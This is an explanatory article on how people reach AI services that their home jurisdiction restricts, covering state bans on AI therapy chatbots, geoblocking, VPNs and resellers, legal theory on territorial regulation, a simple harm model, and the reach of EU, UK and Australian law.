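# Cross-border access to AI services that domestic law restricts

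## Restricted AI services and the routes to them from abroad

Governments disagree about which artificial intelligence (AI) services the public may use. Most of these services run on remote computers that anyone with an internet connection can reach, so a person whose state bans AI therapists, or AI that writes prescriptions, may find the same service across a border. Regulators have faced this problem before, for instance with medical travel and online gambling, but in AI it is only a few years old.

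In Illinois, for example, a state law that took effect on 1 August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Ash, an app that its makers advertised as an AI designed for therapy, stopped accepting people in the state. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* quoted the pop-up that appeared when someone there tried to set up a profile: "we've decided not to operate in Illinois." ChatGPT remained available. Many of the new state laws leave out general chatbots because their makers do not market them for therapy, as Shastri (2025) reported in *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda*, although an unknown number of people use them for that purpose. The Illinois law, the General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, binds those who provide or advertise therapy, so a resident who uses ChatGPT for therapy or finds a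 way back into Ash does not break it.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* lists five states that joined Illinois and Nevada within the year, and Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, still counted seven in total in November. The laws differ. Maine treats AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice, while Colorado also limits what licensed therapists may do with AI. Elsewhere, according to Quartz (2026), Utah allows therapy chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data, so a chatbot that complies with Utah's law can still be illegal in Illinois. It also reports that New York requires therapy chatbots to detect signs of self-harm, and that Texas and Pennsylvania have pursued companies under decades-old consumer-protection and medical-licensing laws.

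### What counts as restricted, and who does the restricting

A restricted AI service is one that the user's home jurisdiction bans, limits to some users (such as adults), or allows only under conditions that the provider does not meet. The home jurisdiction is the country or state where the user lives. The host jurisdiction is the one from which the provider supplies the service, lawfully or at least in practice. Some host jurisdictions pass a shield law, which protects their providers from enforcement by other states or countries.

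The most familiar restrictions come from the user's own government. Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. China blocks some foreign AI sites but not others. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) recorded blocks on ChatGPT, the chatbot-character service Character.AI and Poe, a site for comparing models, but none on the image generator Midjourney.

A supplier's government can also cut off users abroad. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from two of its newest models. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called the order the first export control to target specific AI models. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable both models for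 all customers, including Americans. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Providers also restrict access by country. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. According to its help page *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI may suspend the account of anyone who uses ChatGPT from an unsupported country or offers access to others there.

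These sources overlap. Both OpenAI and the Chinese government block people in Shanghai from using ChatGPT. In Illinois, the legislature wrote the law, but Ash's makers decided to withdraw. The makers of Earkick, a mental health chatbot, found the same law "very muddy" and stayed. Only a rule of the home jurisdiction makes a service "restricted" as defined above. Refusals by a provider or its government are still relevant because users get around them by the same routes and researchers have measured their effects more closely.

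### Addresses, blocks and gatekeepers

Every internet connection has a numerical address, called an IP address, that corresponds roughly to a place. A company can look up a visitor's address and block anyone who seems to be in a given country or state. This practice, called geoblocking, is cheap, but the company learns only where the connection seems to start, not where the visitor lives or which passport they hold. Some companies add further checks, such as requiring a local phone number or payment card.

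A virtual private network (VPN) is software that sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so that the user appears to be there. Because the traffic is encrypted until it reaches that server, the user's internet provider can often detect the VPN but not which sites the user visits. Few governments want to ban VPNs outright, partly because businesses use them to let staff reach office systems from home. Tor, a free network that passes traffic through several volunteers' computers in turn, also hides a user's location.

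Gatekeepers are the intermediaries on which access depends: app stores, search engines, payment firms, internet providers and, for medicines, pharmacies. A chatbot company may have no office, staff or money in the home jurisdiction, but gatekeepers usually do. A regulator that cannot compel the company may therefore be able to compel the firm that lists its app or processes its subscription payments.

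### Five routes

Travel is the oldest route. A person crosses the border, uses the service where it is lawful, and returns with the result. The home regulator can act against the traveller and anyone at home who arranged the trip, but the provider is subject to the host jurisdiction's law. Travelling to use a chatbot is cumbersome, though between neighbouring US states it may take only a drive. Location checks can also affect people travelling the other way. OpenAI warns customers from supported countries that they may have trouble logging in while visiting an unsupported one.

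More often the person stays at home and makes the connection appear to come from another country, usually with a VPN. Only ordinary internet traffic crosses the border, and the provider may not know that it is serving a resident of the home jurisdiction. If the provider has assets or a business in that jurisdiction, the regulator can demand stricter checks. Otherwise the regulator must work through VPN companies and the other gatekeepers.

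In health care, patients can use an AI service abroad without travelling. A patient or clinic sends a questionnaire, a scan or a genetic file to a foreign company, which returns a score, a report or a prescription. The domestic regulator often has jurisdiction over someone involved, because a local clinic sent the file or a local pharmacy has to fill the prescription.

Users may also reach a model through a reseller. Developers sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A shadow API is an unofficial paid service that claims to pass requests to a well-known AI model, including for users in places the developer does not serve. The user's text goes to the reseller and then, if the claim is true, to the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services and found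 that individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them. A regulator that cannot identify the operator can act only against the payment channel. The developer can close the reseller's account if it can find it.

If a developer has published a model, a user can download it and run it at home. Once the file has crossed the border, no foreign company is involved and there is no traffic to block. The regulator can still act against the site that hosts the file or against the user, though most of these laws avoid targeting users. The main limit is technical. Zhang and colleagues note that running leading models locally is often infeasible because many are proprietary or need substantial computing power. This limit may matter less for uses such as image generation or companionship, which may not need the strongest model.

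### Four responses to a restriction

A user who meets a restriction can respond in four ways, and the evidence on AI is hard to read without keeping them apart.

The user may stay with a non-complying provider, which keeps serving people in the home jurisdiction without obeying its rule. The user needs no VPN and may never learn that the rule exists. It is unsettled whether Earkick's users in Illinois belong in this group. Earkick's chief executive maintains that the app does not diagnose anyone, and the company has replaced "empathetic AI counselor" on its website with "chatbot for self care".

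Circumvention means reaching the restricted service despite the block, for example by opening Ash from Illinois through a VPN. Substitution means moving to another provider or another kind of service that the rule does not reach in practice. In Illinois the obvious substitute is a general chatbot, which requires no skill and no border crossing. The user may instead stop using such services and perhaps see a licensed therapist, as the legislators wanted.

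VPN statistics capture circumvention, but not whether other users stopped or switched to a substitute. A fall in visits to the blocked service doesn't distinguish those two outcomes either. Whether the rule did any good also depends on which service people switched to. If one use of the substitute does twice the harm of one use of the original, the relative harm, k, is 2, and a rule that moved most users and stopped few would leave the public worse off. Ash's makers argued roughly this in a message to Illinois users, saying that the law had shut their app and left the more dangerous chatbots alone. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and the message offered no measurement of k.

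### What makes a service high-stakes

The differences between national AI rules that concern regulators here involve services that can do lasting damage to a person's health, money or legal position, that enable sexual abuse, or that foster dependence. Most differences matter little to any individual. Consumers already use AI for work that licensed professionals do, including therapy, tax preparation, legal services and financial advice (MultiState, *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*). Ibarra (2026) reported in *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* that, by some estimates, one in eight teenagers and young adults turns to chatbots for mental health help. Ibarra also described a chatbot character called "Psychologist", which anyone can reach within a few clicks. It offers reassurance and advice above smaller print telling the user to treat all of it as fiction.

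Companion chatbots simulate a friend or partner. The particular worry is that users will become dependent on them, and some lawmakers want to keep them from minors. "Nudify" tools turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual image of a real person, which raises the risk of sexual abuse of someone other than the user.

Because the stakes are high, a ban can also do harm. Shastri reports a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built by a team at Dartmouth College, in which people with anxiety, depression or eating disorders had meaningfully lower symptoms after eight weeks than people who did not use it. Staff monitored every exchange and stepped in when a reply was harmful, so the result does not transfer to an unsupervised app. Still, a regulator cannot assume that blocking a conversation always prevents harm.

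### What researchers have measured, and the four older cases

Few studies directly measure cross-border use of restricted AI services. The closest is a study of scientists, *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024). The researchers trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's early style, including its frequent use of words such as "delve", and ran it on the abstracts of preprints (papers posted before peer review). They estimated that by August 2023 scientists had used ChatGPT on about 22% of preprints from China, where OpenAI does not offer it, and 11% of those from countries with legal access. They found no significant difference between countries with and without legal access in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no major rival. Over the longer period, use in countries without access was 7.9 percentage points higher in biology and medicine,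 and 2.2 points higher in a second collection of preprints weighted towards computing, mathematics and physics.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective in science, but the data support a slightly weaker claim. Chinese scientists who must publish in English have more reason to want a writing assistant than scientists in Britain do, so use might have been higher without the block. To address this, the researchers compare only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again find no sign that the restriction lowered use. But over 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the comparison depends largely on one country. Scientists may also be unusually able and motivated to find workarounds. The study infers AI use from wording, so it cannot distinguish access through a VPN from access through a reseller or a colleague abroad.

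*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared behaviour before and after Italy's ban. It found signs that Italians searched Google for VPNs, and a significant rise in the use of Tor "bridges", entry points that are harder for firewalls to recognise, on the first working day of the ban. Ordinary Tor use barely changed. This pattern is consistent with people looking for ways around the ban, but it doesn't show how many succeeded. Neither study covers therapy, prescribing, companions for minors or sexual images, and there are no reliable figures for those.

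Older cases have to fill part of the gap. Medical travel is the longest-running example of patients who leave a restrictive system and bring the consequences home. Travel for assisted dying is a case in which demand persists even though the home jurisdiction criminalises helping. Offshore gambling, a remote and potentially addictive service that unlicensed firms sell across borders, is the closest commercial parallel to a foreign chatbot. Gambling regulators also track channelisation, the share of spending or play that goes to domestically licensed providers. VPN use, especially to reach blocked websites, is the only one of these cases in which researchers can observe the circumvention tool itself.

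| | Cost of access | Visibility to home authorities | Physical act | Harm to a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted AI services | Often free or a small subscription | Low for private chats; higher once a prescription or a published image exists | None for chat or images; a pharmacy or clinic for medical uses | Usually none directly; severe for people shown in sexual images |
| Medical travel | High: fares, fees, time off | Moderate: complications bring patients to local doctors | Yes | Usually none; possible for donors, surrogates and children in fertility care |
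| Travel for assisted dying | High | High: a death leaves records, and companions may face questions | Yes | Disputed: relatives, and people who may feel pressure to die |
| Offshore gambling | Low to enter, with open-ended losses | Moderate: money passes through banks and payment firms | None | Often indirect, through family and debts |
| VPN use to reach blocked sites | Free or a small subscription | Low for one user; better for traffic as a whole | None | Depends on the site |

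A therapy or companion chatbot is similar to gambling and VPNs in cost and effort. Rates of medical travel are therefore a poor guide to how many people would seek out a banned chatbot, because fares and time off deter most patients before the law does. Gambling is a better guide, but it differs in one large respect. Gamblers have to move money in and hope to move it out, so payment firms can see the trade, while a free chatbot may involve no payment. AI prescribing and embryo testing are closer to medical travel, because a pharmacist or clinic still has to do something physical, often within the home jurisdiction. Sexual images of real people fit none of the four comparisons well, because the user bears little of the harm and the victim may live in a third country whose authorities can reach neither the user nor the provider.

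## Theory: can a national rule work when buyers can go elsewhere?

Lawyers debated this question long before chatbots existed. Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, predicted that laws based on territory would fail online. They argued that such laws work because a government has power over the people within its borders, acts mostly affect people nearby, those people have the best claim to make the rules, and crossing a border gives people notice that the rules have changed. The internet, they said, makes all four less true. A website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one in Belgium does, and visitors may not know where either is. Johnson and Post also anticipated VPNs, noting that a determined user could reconfigure a connection to appear to be in another state or country.

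Johnson and Post also doubted that such laws were legitimate. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed the right to regulate gambling on foreign websites that residents opened at home. If Minnesota could do that, they argued, so could Singapore or Iraq, and every website would have to obey every country's law at once. They proposed that governments treat cyberspace as a separate place and defer to the rules its operators and users made for themselves, as long as those rules did not fundamentally harm the vital interests of people who never entered it. Someone whose photograph a stranger feeds into a nudify tool never entered it, so even on this theory a government could step in. It is less clear that a government could restrict a therapy chatbot, because its users choose to use it.

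Two years later, Goldsmith replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* that people online are still in real places and suffer real harms there, which the governments of those places have an ordinary interest in preventing. He distinguished default laws, which the parties to a deal may replace with their own terms, from mandatory laws, which protect third parties or protect people from their own choices. Self-regulation suits default laws. Bans on AI therapy and on companion chatbots for minors are mandatory laws, so users and providers can't agree to waive them.

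Goldsmith conceded that a country may pass a law that claims to bind the whole world, but can generally enforce it only against people who are present or have assets within its borders, whose own courts will honour its judgments, or whom it can extradite. Foreign courts often refuse to enforce judgments that clash with local policy. Extradition treaties usually require that the act be a crime in both countries, which protects a provider whose host jurisdiction allows the service. American states have more power over one another's companies, because the US Constitution obliges each state to enforce another's judgment if the court that issued it had jurisdiction over the defendant. A state's courts generally have jurisdiction over an out-of-state company only if the company aimed its business at that state.

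A government can regulate everyone else only indirectly. It can penalise local users, require internet providers to screen traffic, or regulate the hardware and software through which the content arrives. These measures make evasion harder but don't end it. Goldsmith thought that was enough, because "regulation need not be perfect to be effective."

Both sides therefore accepted that a determined user would get around a national rule, but they disagreed about whether that meant the rule had failed. Goldsmith judged a rule by whether it made the restricted activity difficult or expensive enough to achieve acceptable control. He left each regulator to define "acceptable" by its own values, so almost any result could pass his test.

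Post (2002), in *Against “Against Cyberanarchy”*, answered that scale changes the problem. He imagined a map with a point of light for every event that affects someone in Singapore. In 1450, nearly all the light would have fallen on and around Singapore. In 1950, the light there would still have traced the country's outline. A map of online events in 2002 would have shown points scattered over the whole globe. Post argued that cross-border disputes had once been rare enough to handle as exceptions, and that a legal system that treated all online activity that way would subject everyone to rules they had never consented to.

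Geoblocking has since weakened part of this objection. In 1995, Bavarian authorities threatened to prosecute the online service CompuServe over discussion groups containing illegal pornography. CompuServe could not block only its German customers, so it cut off the groups worldwide. Thirty years later, Ash could block people in Illinois and keep serving everyone else. A company that can treat users differently by location no longer has to follow the strictest law everywhere, although a small company may still struggle to follow dozens of laws. Geoblocking does not stop users who pretend to be somewhere else.

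### Large firms, small firms and the intermediaries between

Goldsmith and Tim Wu, another law professor, developed the argument about indirect control in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?* They described how governments enforced national law by pressing local intermediaries, the gatekeepers described above. In their best-known case, a French court ordered Yahoo in 2000 to block French users from Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. Movius (2007), reviewing the book, pointed out that Yahoo eventually removed the material for everyone, including Americans who could lawfully buy it, instead of sorting users by location. This gave France what it wanted but caused the spillover that Johnson and Post had feared.

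Movius also objected that the book said too little about users who get around controls. When Ross, an editor at *American Scientist Online*, asked about software said to defeat China's internet filters, Goldsmith replied that if ordinary users in China could find such a tool, so could the Chinese government. That answer is reasonable for a country that employs many censors, but it applies less well to Illinois, which has no firewall and whose legislators did not set out to build one.

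Swire's metaphor of elephants and mice, introduced in 1998 and restated in *Elephants and mice revisited* (2005), explains why indirect control works on some providers and fails on others. "Elephants" are large organisations with major operations in a country. They are powerful but cannot hide, so they will probably have to comply once a law passes. "Mice" are small, mobile operators, such as pornography sites and copyright violators, that reopen on another server or move abroad when someone shuts them down. Each is hard to stop, and there are usually others.

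Swire's metaphor of elephants and mice combines a seller's size with how easily regulators can reach it, but enforcement depends on the second. OpenAI is an elephant in most countries where it does business, and the anonymous sellers behind most of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues found are mice. Many AI companies fit neither description. The makers of Ash and Earkick, for example, are small, but they have names, staff and American customers, and a state attorney general can find them.

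Swire offered four explanations for why so few conflicts between national internet laws reached court: technology sometimes defeats the law, courts lack jurisdiction over many defendants, some countries harmonise their rules, and private systems settle many disputes over transactions. A shortage of court cases about foreign chatbots is therefore poor evidence that people are obeying the rules, since it could equally mean that regulators cannot find the providers.

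The dispute has revived as governments build new digital borders. Chander (2026), in *The National Security Internet*, describes export licences for AI systems and rules that keep data in the hands of local companies, and finds these controls easy to evade. His evidence bears only partly on consumers, because he is most concerned with evasion by foreign governments, which can get the data they want by hacking, spying or buying it. A resident looking for a banned chatbot has fewer resources and may give up sooner.

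### A model of governments and AI companies

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game in which each side anticipates the other's next move. Within one country, the game works as follows.

1. The government decides whether to regulate. It may decline because it thinks the harm small or enforcement too expensive, or because the industry has captured it, meaning that policy now serves the companies.
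2. If there is a rule, companies comply or evade. Compliance is likelier when evasion costs more, or when companies expect the government to get tougher.
3. If companies evade, the government either steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home, or tolerates the evasion.
4. Companies may then leave the market altogether.

The game can end with no rule, compliance, partial evasion, or withdrawal. The third step influences the second because a company that expects toleration has little reason to pay for compliance. If a regulator never pursues evaders, some companies that would otherwise have complied won't. In Illinois, Ash's makers withdrew, and Earkick's case falls somewhere between compliance and evasion.

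Lancieri and colleagues then consider what happens when many countries regulate at once. The countries may keep separate rules and tolerate some evasion, or harmonise them. One large market may set the standard for everyone, as the European Union did when its charger rules led Apple to adopt USB-C worldwide. Or each country may insist on its own rules until companies must build separate products or leave some markets. Writing in 2025, Lancieri and colleagues thought global harmonisation unlikely in the short to medium term. They expected countries to go their own way on the issues that mattered most to them and cooperate selectively on others.

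*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) models governments as competing to promote national interests and companies as behaving strategically, sometimes by capturing the regulator. It presents the resulting choice as a trade-off in which loose coordination lets companies exploit the differences between countries (regulatory arbitrage), while strict national control splits the market.

Consumers, however, make no choices in this game. This omission matters most when a company withdraws. Lancieri and colleagues describe withdrawal as protecting a country's citizens while reducing their access to advanced technology, but it protects them only if they don't switch to another service. A person in Illinois who lost access to Ash could open ChatGPT the same evening.

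### The user's choice

The missing move is a comparison. Let B be the benefit a person expects from the restricted service and C the cost of reaching it, including money, time, skill and any risk to privacy. Let p be the chance of a penalty and F its size, so that pF is the expected penalty. Let A be what the person would get, after costs, from the best lawful alternative, which may be to do nothing. The person seeks out the restricted service if

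B − C − pF > A.

Most restrictions on AI services fall on providers, so pF is usually zero for the user. If the provider stays and ignores the rule, C hardly changes either, and the rule has almost no effect on the comparison. If the provider blocks a place, the result depends on the gap between B and A. Suppose a therapy app is worth 10 units to someone (B) and a general chatbot is worth 8 (A). If getting around the block raises C to 3, that person will stay off the app, because the gap is only 2. If the best alternative is worth only 1, the same block fails, because C would have to exceed 9 to keep them off.

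This makes Goldsmith's point about costs more exact and shows a weakness in it. Small obstacles work best where a close substitute exists, but there they mainly push people to the substitute. A regulator can instead raise A, for example by licensing a safer service or making human therapists easier to see, which draws people away from the restricted service without blocking it.

The comparison assumes that people know their options and weigh them calmly. A teenager attached to one companion character may see no substitute for it, which makes obstacles less effective. Obstacles are more effective if a person in distress gives up at the first error message, but losing access may not help that person.

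### When a leaky rule reduces harm

Suppose that before a ban people use a service 100 times, and that each use does one unit of harm on average. After the ban, s of those uses stop and m move to another provider, where each does k units of harm. The remaining 100 − s − m carry on as before, whether through a VPN or with a provider that ignores the rule. Total harm is then

(100 − s − m) + km.

The ban reduces harm only if this total is below 100, which means that km must be smaller than s + m. Dividing by m gives the test:

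k < 1 + s/m.

If s = 20 and m = 40, the break-even value of k is 1 + 20/40, or 1.5. If the new provider is exactly as harmful as the old one (k = 1), total harm falls from 100 to 80. At k = 1.5 it stays at 100, because the extra harm to those who moved cancels the gain from those who stopped. At k = 2 it rises to 120. These inputs are invented. Experiments on blocked websites are the nearest source of real values for s and m, and audits of resold AI models give an error ratio that can serve as a rough substitute for k.

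The break-even point depends on how many users stop for each one who moves to another provider, not on how many carry on as before. A ban that 90% of users ignore can therefore still do some good, and one that nearly everyone obeys can do harm if most of them move somewhere worse. If nobody stops, the ban helps only when the new provider is safer than the old one. This makes it risky to enforce a ban only against large providers when the alternatives are small, anonymous ones, which have less to lose from carelessness. But k, the harm per use at the new provider relative to the old one, may be below 1, for instance if users move from an unsupervised app to one with trained staff. When users scatter among several providers, k is the average across all the uses that moved.

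The test counts only harm, but people who stop using the service also lose its benefits, which the Therabot trial suggests could be considerable for a supervised chatbot. Suppose each use brings half a unit of benefit, and people who move to another provider benefit as much as before. Each use that stops then reduces net harm by only half a unit, and the break-even k in the example drops from 1.5 to 1.25. If the benefit exceeds one unit, every use that stops is a net loss, and the ban can succeed only by moving people to a safer provider.

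New users can also change the result. Publicity about a ban may attract people who had never heard of the service. If they add 10 uses at the new provider, the total there rises to 50, and k must be below 60/50, or 1.2. A ban may also deter people who would have started later. A count of existing uses misses both groups.

Harm to third parties is harder to include. For nudify tools, k must measure what happens to the people pictured. A foreign tool might do more damage than a domestic one even if its images are no worse, because it keeps copies or ignores deletion requests. Adding all benefits and harms into one total also allows a gain for many users to outweigh a severe injury to one victim, and a legislature may reasonably reject that trade-off.

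The calculation suits outright bans best, because a rule that sets conditions can also make the service safer for people who keep using it. If such a rule reduces harm by a tenth for the 40 uses that remain in the example, the break-even k rises to 1.6. People who keep using the service can also end up worse off. For example, a service that misjudges which country a VPN user is in may offer the wrong crisis line. The regulator should then count that user among those who moved, with a separate k.

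### Punishing citizens for what they do abroad

A government could also raise the expected penalty by punishing users. For people who travel, this means punishing them for something that was lawful where they did it. In *Circumvention Tourism*, Cohen (2012) argues that governments should do so more often. His cases are medical: female genital cutting, abortion, reproductive technology and assisted suicide. He assumes that the ban at home is justified and asks whether a legislator who supports it should extend it to citizens abroad. Cohen calls this an "internalist" question in a later reply to a critic, *A Response to The Flaw in Formalist Accounts of Circumvention Tourism* (2022). The argument gives people who think the ban itself is wrong no reason to extend it.

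Cohen starts with an easy case in which two Americans, Ben and John, visit "Murder Island", where murder is legal, and Ben kills John. Cohen expects everyone to agree that the United States should prosecute. The reasons for banning murder, to punish a wrong and deter others, don't depend on where it happens. Ben still enjoys his country's diplomatic protection and could have given up his citizenship. John was a citizen too, and Ben can escape the law only if John loses its protection. An exemption for acts abroad would also be unfair, because it would favour those who can afford to travel.

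The bioethicist Guido Pennings takes the opposite view. He argues that a ban can settle only which services are available within a country, and that letting people look abroad shows the minimum of respect for their moral autonomy. He also finds the fairness argument strange coming from those who passed the ban, because repealing it would spare both rich and poor the journey. Cohen answers that a legislator who believes in the ban wants the practice to end, and that it is a further wrong if only the rich can avoid the law.

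Seth Kreimer, a legal scholar writing about travel between American states, questions whether people consent to carry their home law with them. He argues that a poor woman who stays in Mississippi because her family and job are there has hardly agreed to its law, and that her duty to support its institutions may end at the state line. Cohen replies that the point about consent would also undermine Mississippi's law inside Mississippi, and that killing a fellow citizen damages the society wherever it happens. The second reply is persuasive for murder but weaker for less serious harms and for harms that fall on the person who chose to travel.

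Cohen accepts several limits. A country may have reason to hold back if the other country credibly threatens severe retaliation, or if their difference is "peripheral", meaning that they share an aim and differ only over the means. Illinois and Utah arguably differ in this way over AI therapy, since both want to protect people in distress. Cohen admits that whether a difference counts as peripheral depends on how broadly one describes the law. He concludes that international law permits but does not require countries to punish their citizens in his medical cases. The current bans on AI therapy are all state laws, and Cohen is much less sure that a single American state could do the same. He also thinks the moral case is weaker for states, because state citizenship is a weaker bond and a federal system lets states experiment.

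Cohen's argument for extending domestic bans to citizens abroad barely applies to most AI services. If the law binds only the provider, the user commits no offence that a legislature could extend. A person who uses a VPN at home is still in the country, so the home jurisdiction can apply any ordinary territorial law that covers the use, but detecting the use is difficult. The argument applies most strongly to a traveller who makes a sexual image of a fellow citizen in a place where that is legal, because, as in the Murder Island example, one citizen injures another without their consent. With AI therapy, the user and the supposed victim are the same person. Cohen recognises that assisted suicide differs from murder in this respect, but still favours extending most bans on assisted suicide to citizens abroad.

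### Does exit relieve pressure for reform?

If people can get what they want elsewhere, they may stop pressing to change the law at home. Cohen calls this the "safety valve" effect and regards it as a possible reason not to punish travellers. Suppose US law bans murder except on Murder Island, and 100 Americans are murdered each year. If closing the loophole would lead a powerful elite to repeal the whole ban, and the number would then rise to 1,000, someone who wants fewer murders should keep the loophole. An opponent of a ban would object to the same effect, because easy access elsewhere reduces the pressure to repeal a bad law.

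Cohen gives two real examples of places where people could go elsewhere and reform came slowly. Quebec prohibited private insurance for services that its public health plan covered until the Canadian Supreme Court's *Chaoulli* decision in 2005, and wealthier residents could pay for care abroad in the meantime. New York allowed divorce only for adultery until 1967, while influential people got divorces in Mexico that New York courts recognised. Cohen finds it plausible that the option to go elsewhere slowed reform, but he doesn't measure the effect and doubts that it always occurs, because people must foresee that they will need the service and organise in time to press for reform. Travel may also speed reform, if people who see a permissive system working come home less willing to support the ban.

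AI services change these conditions in ways that can both reduce and sustain pressure for reform. A VPN or a general chatbot is cheap, so exit is open to far more people than the wealthy few in Cohen's examples, and fewer users may feel a need to campaign. But when a customer switches to ChatGPT, the maker of a blocked therapy app loses revenue and has a strong reason to keep lobbying. Ash's message to users in Illinois was already an argument for reform. The safety valve should therefore be weakest where a specialised company has lost its market, and strongest where such a company still collects subscriptions from people who get around the block.

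### What an unenforced rule can still achieve

Supporters of a ban that people can evade may argue that it expresses public disapproval even if few obey it. Cohen cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on this "expressive function" of law, which might justify a criminal prohibition without adequate enforcement. But he also raises the concern that a law nobody enforces makes people less willing to follow other laws. He doesn't think theory can settle which effect is larger, and he considers rigorous testing almost impossible.

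Part of the claim can still be tested. If disapproval changes behaviour, it should lower the benefit people expect from the restricted service, and some should stop using it even though they could easily get around the block. The harm test would already include these people in s, so adding expressive value as a separate benefit would count the same effect twice. If nobody changes their behaviour, the supporter has to argue that public condemnation is worth having for its own sake, which is a coherent position but not one that evidence about harm can support.

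People must also receive and understand a law's message for it to have any effect, and users of a non-complying provider may not. An Illinois resident who can still confide in a general chatbot could easily conclude that the state objects more to the label "therapy" than to the conversation. A ban on sexual images of real people sends a clearer message because it condemns an act against an identifiable victim, whichever tool the user chooses.

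## Legal texts: how far AI laws reach foreign providers and domestic users

Goldsmith's point that a country can claim to bind the whole world but enforce its law against few rests on a standard distinction in international law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to make a rule that covers someone, while jurisdiction to enforce is its power to make that person obey or pay. A state can enforce its rules only on its own territory unless another state helps.

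To regulate a foreign company, a legislature needs some connection between the company and the legislature's own territory. AI and internet laws mostly use three: the company offers its service to local people, someone uses the output locally, or the service affects local people whether or not the company sought them out.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses the first two connections. Its scope clause, reproduced in *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers providers that put an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. This includes a free chatbot if a company supplies it commercially. The clause also covers providers and "deployers" (those who use a system professionally, such as a clinic) outside the EU if the system's output "is used in the Union". For example, if a clinic in Lyon sends a genetic file to an American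 company whose software returns a score, the act applies because the clinic uses the score in the EU, even if the company has never offered its software there.

*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that Article 2 requires only that an AI system's output be used in the EU, while a recital, part of the act's explanatory preamble, refers to output "intended to be used" there. The difference matters if a chatbot company geoblocks the EU and someone in Lyon gets in through a VPN. Read literally, Article 2 covers the company, but under the recital's wording it would be exempt. Recitals guide interpretation but can't override an article, so the company has no complete defence. A regulator would have little reason to pursue a firm that had honestly tried to stay out of the EU, but the ambiguity is riskier for a firm whose block is a formality.

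Article 2 determines only whether the act applies. The duties depend on the kind of system, and in July 2026 the EU postponed many of them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives new deadlines in 2027 and 2028 for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices. Foreign providers of such systems must appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that keeps their documents and answers to the authorities, but the EU has postponed that duty too. Foreign providers of general-purpose models have needed a representative since August 2025, with an exception for many open-source models. A company that plans to ignore the act is unlikely to appoint one, and an ordinary companion app or nudify tool doesn't need one.

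Two sets of rules already apply to consumer services. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that transparency duties have been in force since 2 August 2026. They require a chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Article 5 bans some practices outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that exploit people's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban might cover a companion chatbot built to exploit a child's attachment, but the act does not ban companion chatbots or AI therapy as such.

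Two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the bans if it markets a system intended for such material, or if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates the material and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. The provider must take into account users who try to get round its safeguards, so the bans can apply to a general image generator as well as a dedicated nudify app. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system to generate such material.

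However, most people who make such images are not deployers, because the act exempts what DATUREX's *Art. 2 AI Act* calls "purely personal non-professional use". The act covers a business that sells the images but probably not a teenager who makes one of a classmate at home, although a prosecutor could argue that a sexual image of an unwilling person is not purely personal.

### European, British and Australian rules compared

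| Law | Connection with the territory | Who carries the duty | Private users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | System on the EU market, or output used in the EU | Providers and professional deployers; importers and distributors | Exempt for purely personal use |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Offering goods or services to people in the EU, or monitoring their behaviour there | Organisations that decide how to use personal data, and their contractors | Exempt for purely personal or household activity |
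| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | UK target market, a significant number of UK users, or a material risk of significant harm to people there | Providers; under a court order, also payment firms, advertisers and internet providers | No offence in visiting a site; offences for sending some kinds of content |
| Australian Online Safety Act 2021 | People in Australia can access the material | Providers; on notice, also search engines and app stores | No offence in visiting a site; penalties for posting intimate images without consent |

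The GDPR applies to free services as well as paid ones, so it covers a foreign chatbot that seeks European users and stores their conversations. Italy's data protection authority relied on it for the four-week ban on ChatGPT. The harm test in the British act can cover even a site that never sought British visitors. But the act was written for search engines, pornography sites and services where users see one another's posts, so a chatbot that talks to one person at a time may fall outside it. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* reports proposals for UK restrictions on AI chatbots.

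Britain and Australia both accept that some users can get past geoblocks. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, treats the decision to block UK visitors instead of protecting them as the service's own. Its *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* acknowledges that VPN users may bypass such a block and lose the act's protections. Ofcom expects the block to be effective, and a service that promotes ways around it may still count as targeting British users.

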